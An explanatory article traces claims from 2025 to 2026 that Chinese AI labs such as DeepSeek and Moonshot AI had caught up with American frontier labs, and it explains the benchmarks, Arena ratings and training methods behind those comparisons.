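# Claims after DeepSeek that China had closed the frontier AI gap

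## What the frontier is and which labs are being compared

The claim that China has closed the frontier AI gap is that the best models from Chinese developers now match, or nearly match, the best from American developers. It became common in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model anyone could download, and American technology shares fell. Journalists, officials, executives and research institutes have repeated the claim since, but they do not all mean the same thing by it, which explains part of the dispute over whether it is true.

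The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. But capability is not one quantity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, calls it "jagged" because the same systems pass very hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. It is also not always clear which models count, because labs keep some of their models to themselves, at least for a while. In 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal standard. Most comparisons leave such models out because outsiders cannot test them.

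### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. Training a model means searching for good values for its parameters.

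In pre-training, the first stage, developers run an enormous body of text through the network, which predicts each next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct tokens become a little more probable. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used 33 trillion for V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At the leading labs, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but is not very good at answering questions or following instructions.

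Developers refine a base model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of good answers; DeepSeek collected 1.5 million examples for V3. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The rating can reflect human preferences or come from a mechanical check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Post-training used to be a small part of the work. For V3, it took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million hours of chip time. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model, and less from size alone.

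Reasoning models are the main product of that shift. Before it gives an answer, a reasoning model writes out a long stretch of intermediate working, its "chain of thought". DeepSeek explained how it got a model to do this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers took V3's base model and trained a trial version, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers. For each question they had the model produce 16 responses. A rule gave credit for a correct final answer and for setting out the working in the required format, and took no interest in how the working went. The algorithm then compared each response with the others in its group:

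advantage = (reward of this response − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the credit for format. Each correct response then has an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6, so training makes responses like the correct ones more likely and responses like the wrong ones less likely. With this method, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

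During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, although nobody had asked for longer ones. They were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 with further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

By 2026 the training process had grown more elaborate. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them all. This last step is a form of distillation, or training one model on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models. There is a separate dispute over whether Chinese labs have done it with American models, and how much they gained.

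A reasoning model generally does better on hard problems when it does more reasoning, so developers offer the same weights at several levels of effort. The level used therefore matters in every comparison of scores. "DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max", which appears in DeepSeek's charts, is V4-Pro at its highest effort level.

### Total and active parameters

Reports on Chinese models often give two sizes: the total number of parameters and the much smaller number used for each token. A conventional "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token.

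DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, or about 5.5%, are active for a given token. It has 61 layers. All but the first three contain one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others, of which eight are used for each token. A router scores each of the 256 by comparing the token's current internal representation with a stored vector for that expert, then picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the output of the shared expert. Routing of this kind can collapse, with a few experts getting most of the tokens and the rest going unused. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score when the router selects experts, and during training lowers it for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Any division of labour among the experts emerges in training rather than being assigned.

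The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, in training and in use. The total count determines how much memory the model needs. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta, has 11 times V3's active parameters, although V3 has more parameters in total. Chinese developers have since taken the design much further. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reports 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are active. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computing went into it.

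### What "open-weight" includes

People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights as files. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, alter it, and keep it even if the developer later withdraws it.

The press often calls such models "open-source", as in Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, but they do not meet the stricter definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to come with its parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open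 releases and found that none supplied the required information about training data. Some projects do publish everything. Lambert, a researcher who builds such models, names Pythia and OLMo, both from American non-profit groups, in his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026).

The missing training data matters for more than legal reasons. Outsiders who have the weights can test a model as much as they like, but they cannot check whether its training text included the test questions or whether another company's model wrote some of that text.

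Licences vary too. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything if they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 is free for most users, but a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must negotiate a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Very large consumer products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Even users with permission to run K3 may lack the hardware, since Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends linked systems of 64 or more accelerator chips.

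### The developers

Four Chinese developers come up repeatedly. The hedge fund High-Flyer spun off its AI research arm as DeepSeek in July 2023, under the fund's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which come in many sizes and which other researchers often build on. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai makes the GLM models and was formerly called Zhipu AI (SiliconANGLE, *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing*, 2025), the name used in many sources. It began at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Caixin Global (2026) reported that it raised HK$4.17 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

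The American labs in the comparison are mostly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three keep their strongest models closed.

Many measurements compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, which can lead readers to equate "open" with Chinese and "closed" with American. The result measures the gap between China and the United States only while the best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American. American labs also release open-weight models. Meta did much to establish the practice in 2023 with Llama, OpenAI published a pair called gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google publishes a family called Gemma.

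### What a benchmark measures

Nearly all the evidence about the gap comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The AIME is one of the simplest, since every answer is a number and a program can mark it. Other benchmarks use multiple-choice science questions, or give the model a task on a computer and check whether it was completed. When quality is a matter of judgment, some benchmarks have people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which, then compute ratings from the votes, much as chess federations do from game results.

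A model's benchmark score depends on how the test is run. R1-Zero averaged 77.9% on the AIME with single attempts, but the same weights scored 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one. In Moonshot's launch table, K3 scores 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and 56.0% when it may use tools. On computer tasks, results also depend on the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the output. For several of these tests, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness, ran some rivals in theirs, and copied other scores from published leaderboards. This is not improper, and Moonshot discloses it in footnotes, but a difference of a point or two in such a table may have little to do with the models.

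A more basic concern is that benchmarks overstate what all models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better on tests than in messier practical work. This makes the measured gap between developers wrong only if it inflates some developers' scores more than others', perhaps because their training data resembled the test questions more closely.

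### Four things "closed the gap" can mean

The simplest meaning of "closed the gap" is that Chinese and American models get equal scores today. Checking this requires results on the same tests, at the same date and under similar conditions, and some agreement on which tests matter and which American models to include. The answer can change overnight with a single release from either side.

Someone else may mean that the lag is short, so that Chinese labs reach a given level soon after American labs first reached it. Testing this claim requires a dated history of past models as well as current scores. The research group Epoch AI reports the distance between open-weight and closed models both as points on its capability index and as months, and the two need not move together. If a Chinese model is six points below the frontier and the frontier has been rising by one point a month, the model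 is six months behind. If the frontier has been rising by three points a month, the model is two months behind. When progress is fast, labs can therefore have a short lag and still be far behind in scores. The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found different lags for benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones.

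Another kind of leadership is among open-weight models, a comparison that excludes the closed American models. A Chinese lab can lead this group and remain well behind the frontier, and in principle it could lead only because American companies choose not to release the weights of their best models. *DeepSeek-V4*, in its summary of results, puts its model at the top of the open models but some months behind the best closed models on reasoning. Evidence of leadership among open models can also include how many people download them and build on them, in addition to test scores.

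The most ambitious version of the claim is a forecast that Chinese labs can stay level. Even complete and accurate scores for today's models would not settle it, because a lab may draw level once, through great effort or help it cannot count on again, and then fall behind, while a lab that trails today might have what it needs to catch up later. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The relevant evidence is how many advanced chips Chinese companies can obtain, how much they can afford to spend, and how much of their progress depends on having American models to learn from.

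## What was claimed, from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most claims that China had caught up followed the release of a new Chinese model, usually in the same sequence. A Chinese lab released the model with a table comparing its scores to those of American rivals. Within days an outside firm ranked it, and journalists and commentators treated the ranking as a comparison of the two countries. Weeks or months later an American lab released a stronger model. People who denied that the gap had closed were often looking at a different point in this cycle, or using another of the four meanings.

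### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 with the words "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". OpenAI had introduced a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Later in the announcement, DeepSeek limited the comparison to "Math, code, and reasoning tasks". Both versions claim that R1's scores equalled those of a single American model.

DeepSeek's detailed results fit the narrower version better. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for R1 and o1 on 11 measures, and R1 leads on five. In competition mathematics the two are less than a point apart. But o1 correctly answered 47.0% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with 30.1% for R1. o1 also led by about eight points on Aider, which tests how well a model edits code in several programming languages. DeepSeek's researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because, they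 explain, they could not easily reach OpenAI's service from mainland China.

OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in an online broadcast on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). The table compares the scores OpenAI announced that day with those DeepSeek published for o1 and R1. The o3 score on SWE-bench Verified comes from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*.

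| Test | o1 | R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 75.7% | 71.5% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rated as in chess) | 2,061 | 2,029 | 2,727 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% | 71.7% |

OpenAI's December slides gave slightly different scores for o1, including 83.3% on the AIME and 1,891 on Codeforces. The scores in the o1 column can therefore vary by several points in either direction, but they remain far below o3's.

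Customers could not use o3 yet, but OpenAI opened it to outside safety researchers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to launch the smaller o3-mini around the end of January and the full model shortly afterwards. o3-mini came out on 31 January, 11 days after R1, and o3 in April. So on the tests where R1 matched o1, it matched the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling, but not the best one OpenAI had shown publicly. Whether China had "caught up" in January 2025 depends a good deal on whether the frontier includes o3.

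Alexandr Wang was the first prominent American to make the claim. He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. On 23 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told CNBC that DeepSeek's model was "the top performing, or roughly on par with the best American models". According to a GoTranscript transcript, he based this on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test that Scale AI had released that day and on which no model had scored above 10%. He named o1 as the American model for comparison. Slashdot's headline, *Scale AI CEO Says China Has Quickly Caught the US With DeepSeek*, applied this one exam result to the two countries as a whole.

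Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, is a third-party website that ranks models by its visitors' blind votes. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, on 24 January R1 tied for first with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in the version of the ranking that corrects for answer length and formatting.

On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted a comparison that caught on: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, before the United States launched its own. Taken literally, the comparison would put China ahead, which DeepSeek itself had not claimed. Andreessen gave no score and no estimate of the gap in months. The post makes most sense as a warning about who might lead in future, which is closest to the last of the four meanings.

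The press was more explicit. Hetzner (2025) wrote the next morning, in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, that R1 suggested China "has caught up to the United States" and might be about to overtake it. Much of the article is about money. R1 appeared cheap to train and run, anyone could build on it, and DeepSeek's free app had topped the App Store charts. These would be reasons to expect trouble for American companies even if R1 were somewhat worse than o1.

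On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, fell by almost 17%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported, citing Forbes, that no company had ever lost so much value in a day. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell less if labs could make models like R1 with fewer top-end chips. An investor could believe that and still think China was behind. The fear eased quickly, and *US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock* reported that Nvidia's shares rose 8.8% the next day.

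President Trump told a meeting of House Republicans that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. In the same remarks, reported in Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), he called it "a positive" that China might have found a faster and cheaper way to build AI, and hoped American companies could do the same instead of spending billions.

### The first counter-claims

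Some skeptics that week questioned DeepSeek's account of how it had made R1 without disputing the model's scores. Fortune (2025) quoted Wang as saying he believed the company had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls barred it from buying. Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment firm Baird, did not dispute the scores either, but he thought the reaction was overblown and suggested that American firms could have built such a model if they had wanted to.

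Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most detailed reply in an essay at the end of January, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought the real innovation was V3, the model underneath R1, and compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, 9 to 12 months after Anthropic trained Sonnet, yet Sonnet was still "notably ahead" in many tests. He wrote that it was fair to say DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older", at a good deal less cost.

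Amodei conceded that R1's scores equaled o1's, writing that it "essentially replicates" o1 at similar scale and with similar results. He attributed this to timing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every lab was spending little on it, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He rejected the forecast that China would stay level, because once labs were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this stage, the number of chips each lab had would decide the result. Amodei was a competitor of DeepSeek's, and his essay mainly argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

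*Anthropic CEO*, a reply on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, disputed the size of the gap in months. It said the Sonnet that beat V3 at tasks such as coding was a later update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the original released months earlier. It also disagreed about the trend, saying that Chinese open models had caught up with American closed ones and, given their momentum, "might be taking the lead soon".

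Academics mostly repeated the simple version of the claim. Around the Lunar New Year, the Stanford research scholar Mok wrote in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that R1 matched o1 and V3 matched GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, at a small fraction of the price.

### The rest of 2025

In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 and presented its largest version as competitive with models including o1, o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison did not include OpenAI's full o3, which had come out about two weeks earlier.

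DeepSeek updated R1 in May, releasing the new version as R1-0528. The newsletter article *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* said the new version approached the performance of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and led all open models. Anthropic had tested the same model and reached a different conclusion, which Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, reported in September to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) put R1-0528 about six months behind the American frontier in most of the areas Anthropic assessed. It was generally behind both Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February, and the Claude 4 models, released the same month as R1-0528.

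Clark also said the original R1 had "temporarily narrowed the lead" from 18 months to six. Anthropic found it competitive in mathematics but behind on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond, which agrees with DeepSeek's own table. If R1 cut the lead to six months in January and R1-0528 was again about six months behind in May, as Clark also said, the lead had not grown back, which is hard to reconcile with "temporarily". Clark, like Amodei, was asking for stricter export controls in the same document, and his evidence came from his own company's tests.

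The next model to revive talk of parity was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released on 6 November 2025. Moonshot reported that it scored 44.9% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent test, against 41.7% for GPT-5, the best-known American model, which OpenAI had released in August. Later that month, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

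### Five estimates, January to April 2026

On a CNBC podcast on 16 January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said of Chinese models, "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point," as quoted in Gülen (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*. He added that they were closer than people had expected one or two years earlier. Gülen presented the remark as a correction to people who thought the gap was larger, but it can also support the view that China was still behind. Hassabis did not specify the number of months or name a test.

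In April, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence made a much stronger claim in its annual AI Index. Its researchers wrote in a summary that China had been gradually gaining ground and that "this year it appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the underlying comparison, which used Arena ratings. In May 2023, the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7%.

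Stanford's AI Index claimed nearly equal scores on one ranking at one date. Headline writers left out the ranking, as in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The index also included figures that showed the United States ahead, but these got less attention. It counted 50 top models from the United States and 30 from China, and American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's.

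On 14 April, the day Caixin Global's article appeared, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke at an event in Washington. *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (Curtis, 2026) reports that he dismissed a question suggesting that China was rapidly catching up, but put the American lead at just three to six months. His confidence came from Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model available only to a small number of selected organisations. Bessent called it a "step function change" and said that catching up after such a jump becomes very difficult.

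Bessent did not say how he arrived at his estimate that China was "three to six months" behind. Six weeks later, at the end of May, he told a White House briefing that China was second and "trailing substantially", this time without giving a figure, according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. No major event in between obviously explains the change of tone. The two statements are compatible, since a short lag can still mean a large gap in scores, and they may well describe the same estimate.

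DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, ten days after Bessent's first remark. The company again said that its model rivalled the leading American ones on major benchmarks, and that it beat all other open models. But in the accompanying technical paper, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", the same range Bessent had given. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), an assessment of the model by three fellows of the American think tank, includes the quotation. Developers have reason to flatter their own models, so the concession carries more weight than most of the estimates from American rivals.

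One of the three fellows, Chris McGuire, thought the true figure was a little higher. He wrote that V4 was comparable in reasoning and multi-step computer tasks to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which American labs had released about six months earlier. He found this consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead and saw no evidence that the gap was shrinking. He thought it might even be widening, because American labs were using AI to speed up their own research. His colleague Jessica Brandt also put the lead at seven months. The third, Michael Horowitz, agreed that American models were ahead but called this "the wrong question", because a cheap, open model that is good enough may spread further than the best one. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that V4 was about eight months behind.

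V4 caused far less alarm than R1 had in January 2025. DeepSeek made similar kinds of claims for both models, but this time it published its own estimate of the distance to the frontier, and American labs announced Mythos and GPT-5.5 in the same month.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

The alarm returned when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its own results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted from these results that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

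The American news site Axios described the result differently in three articles over three days. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published on the day of the release, said China "appears to be rapidly erasing" the American lead. *China just erased America's AI lead*, published the next day, began by declaring that America's "commanding lead" was gone, and others repeated its headline. On 18 July, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said K3 had "all but erased" the lead.

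The evidence for the headline was again Arena. K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. In the broader text ranking, K3 finished above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June, and cost 40% less. The headline is a claim of equal scores, but the article makes a more modest claim about lag, that K3 had caught up with models which defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". The Axios reporters also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which might restore some of the American lead. They argued that even then China had shown it could close the gap quickly, and this argument does not depend on the headline still being true in August.

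On Saturday 18 July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a similar claim in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Its central sentence, quoted in Shen (2026), *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, said that the best Chinese models were conventionally thought to be six to eight months behind, but that the gap "has now closed to something approaching a matter of weeks". The report therefore describes a short lag, although its title suggests parity, as was also the case at Axios.

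Shen also reported K3's place on a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines selected benchmarks into a single index. K3 ranked below only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from the two American labs, and above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which those models had only recently replaced. The description of the gap as "weeks" came from this ranking.

Other estimates from the same fortnight were more cautious:

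- Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote on 22 July that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". Some experts had put it at three years or more in late 2022. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model.
- DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) had China "lagging by just a few months" on 23 July, after having been up to five years behind.
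- Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cited analysts who said that K3 narrowed the American lead.
- In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a recording from 30 July by the American think tank, the gap was "much smaller than people had thought" and perhaps still getting narrower.

Washington Examiner's *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift* contrasted the government's estimate with the Arena results. It pointed out that CAISI had found DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind in the spring, and that less than three months later Arena ranked K3 first in six of seven key categories. Both results can be correct, because they concern different models from different companies and come from different kinds of test. Fedasiuk sounded less certain a few days after his report. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," he told Chow, for an article about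 what the American government should do next.

The K3 headlines were premature in one respect, because K3 was still in effect a closed model when Axios announced the end of the American lead. DeepSeek had published R1's weights with the model, but Moonshot did not plan to release K3's until 27 July.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on Friday 23 October 2026. It is the same underlying model as K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. On its Kimi website, the company wrote that K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" on coding, agentic and knowledge benchmarks. "Or approaches" makes this a weaker claim than DeepSeek's "on par" in January 2025. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with the American models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whereas in July it had compared K3 with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6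 Sol.

Moonshot's results varied a lot from test to test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has models complete practical jobs by typing commands into a computer, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, between GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects, it beat both. But Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 on a version of Terminal-Bench for scientific computing, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for Astra.

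Franzen also reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 11 points more than K3, and ranked fourth overall. In July, only two models had ranked above K3. Moonshot had therefore improved its score by a large margin in three months without moving up the ranking, although K3.1 Pro did pass GPT-6 Astra.

The headlines were correspondingly smaller. Franzen wrote that K3.1 Pro would "almost certainly take the crown" among open-weight models once Moonshot published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November. In the same article, Franzen mentioned allegations on the social network X that paid influencers had promoted the model.

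The main claims, with what others said against parity at about the same time, were these:

| Date | Claim | Evidence offered | Meaning | Against parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek: R1 "on par with OpenAI-o1" | Its own benchmark table | Equal scores | OpenAI had announced o3 a month earlier |
| 23 January 2025 | Wang: "roughly on par with the best American models" | Humanity's Last Exam | Equal scores | Amodei: V3 is close to American models "7-10 months older" |
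| 26 January 2025 | Andreessen: "AI's Sputnik moment" | None given | Closest to a forecast | Amodei: parity in reasoning models is temporary |
| May 2025 | *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*: R1-0528 approaches o3 | Benchmarks | Nearly equal scores; open-weight lead | Clark: about six months behind |
| April 2026 | Stanford: China "nearly erased any U.S. lead" | Arena ratings | Nearly equal scores | Bessent: three to six months behind |
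| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek: V4 is the best open model | Its own benchmark table | Open-weight lead | DeepSeek: "3 to 6 months" behind the frontier; two Council on Foreign Relations fellows: about seven |
| 17 July 2026 | Axios: "China just erased America's AI lead" | Arena rankings | Equal scores | DW: "just a few months" behind |
| 18 July 2026 | Fedasiuk: "a matter of weeks" | K3's performance | Short lag | Shen: K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
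| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot: K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches" the best closed models | Its own benchmark table | Nearly equal scores | Franzen: 25 to 30 points behind in scientific computing |

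## Why leaderboards show near parity

The strongest parity claims of 2026 drew on two leaderboards, Arena and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Both ranked Chinese models near the top for much of the year, but the size of the gap depends on how each leaderboard calculates its scores.

### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote.

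To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from contests between pairs. It gives each AI model a rating and assumes that A's chance of beating B depends only on d, A's rating minus B's:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. Using 400 points for ten-to-one odds is a convention from chess. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

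The method can compare models that have never been matched directly, because odds multiply. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B does equally well against C, then A's odds against C should be 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance of winning. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction.

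### What "2.7%" means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1,503 in March 2026. The best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0 from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had 1,464. By the rating formula, that 39-point difference means the American model would win about 56% of blind comparisons between the two, if ties count as half a win for each side.

The reported 2.7% gap is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage has no fixed meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would change the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would change it to 8.4%, but Claude would still win 56% of the votes.

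Percentages of this kind also make almost any gap look small. In May 2023, according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, the small Vicuna-13B, by 174 points, or 15.2%. Under the rating formula, that lead corresponds to winning 73% of votes, and few people who used both models would have called GPT-4 only 15% better. The report also describes the gap between the United States and China as staying in "single digits" over the past year. With ratings near 1,464, a single-digit percentage lead can be as large as about 146 points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of votes.

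The long-term narrowing is nevertheless real. In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points, which implied that the best American model would win about 85% of votes or more. By February 2025, Stanford HAI put DeepSeek's R1 at 1,400 and OpenAI's o1 at 1,405, which implied that o1 would win 50.7% of votes. The same report says elsewhere that DeepSeek briefly "surpassed" the top American systems, but these two scores do not show that. A five-point gap is too small to show which model is better, since even 10,000 direct votes between two models would leave an error of about seven points either way. A 39-point lead is harder to attribute to chance. By mid-May 2026 the American lead was 29 points, this time over Baidu's Ernie 5.1, which implied that the American model would win 54% of votes.

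The gap between open and closed models, by contrast, shrank to 7 points in August 2024 and was back to 49 in March 2026. Tunguz (2026) charted the same ratings and found that the two groups stayed close for nearly a year after R1, until closed models pulled ahead with GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5.

American labs were close together on Arena too. In March 2026 OpenAI's best model was 22 points below Anthropic's and 17 points above ByteDance's Dola-Seed, so it was closer to the Chinese model than to the other American one. The best labs may really have been that close, but votes may also be an imprecise way to tell strong models apart.

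### What votes reward

Much of what people ask a chatbot is easy for any good model. Suppose that on 80% of requests both answers are fine and voters choose roughly at random, while on the other 20%, the hard ones, the American model wins four times out of five. Its overall share is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%, as in Stanford's comparison. A 39-point lead in the overall rating could therefore reflect either near equality on every request or a large American advantage on the hard ones. Arena publishes separate rankings for harder requests, but voters are least able to check the answers to those.

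Voters also respond to presentation. Arena's researchers found in 2024 that longer answers, and answers with more headings, lists and bold type, tended to win more votes. They now offer "style control", which statistically adjusts ratings for length and formatting. When they introduced it, GPT-4o mini, a small model with a surprisingly high rating, fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Stanford HAI used ratings with style control on, so its figures already account for the most obvious padding. The adjustment does not correct for confident answers with errors that voters cannot detect.

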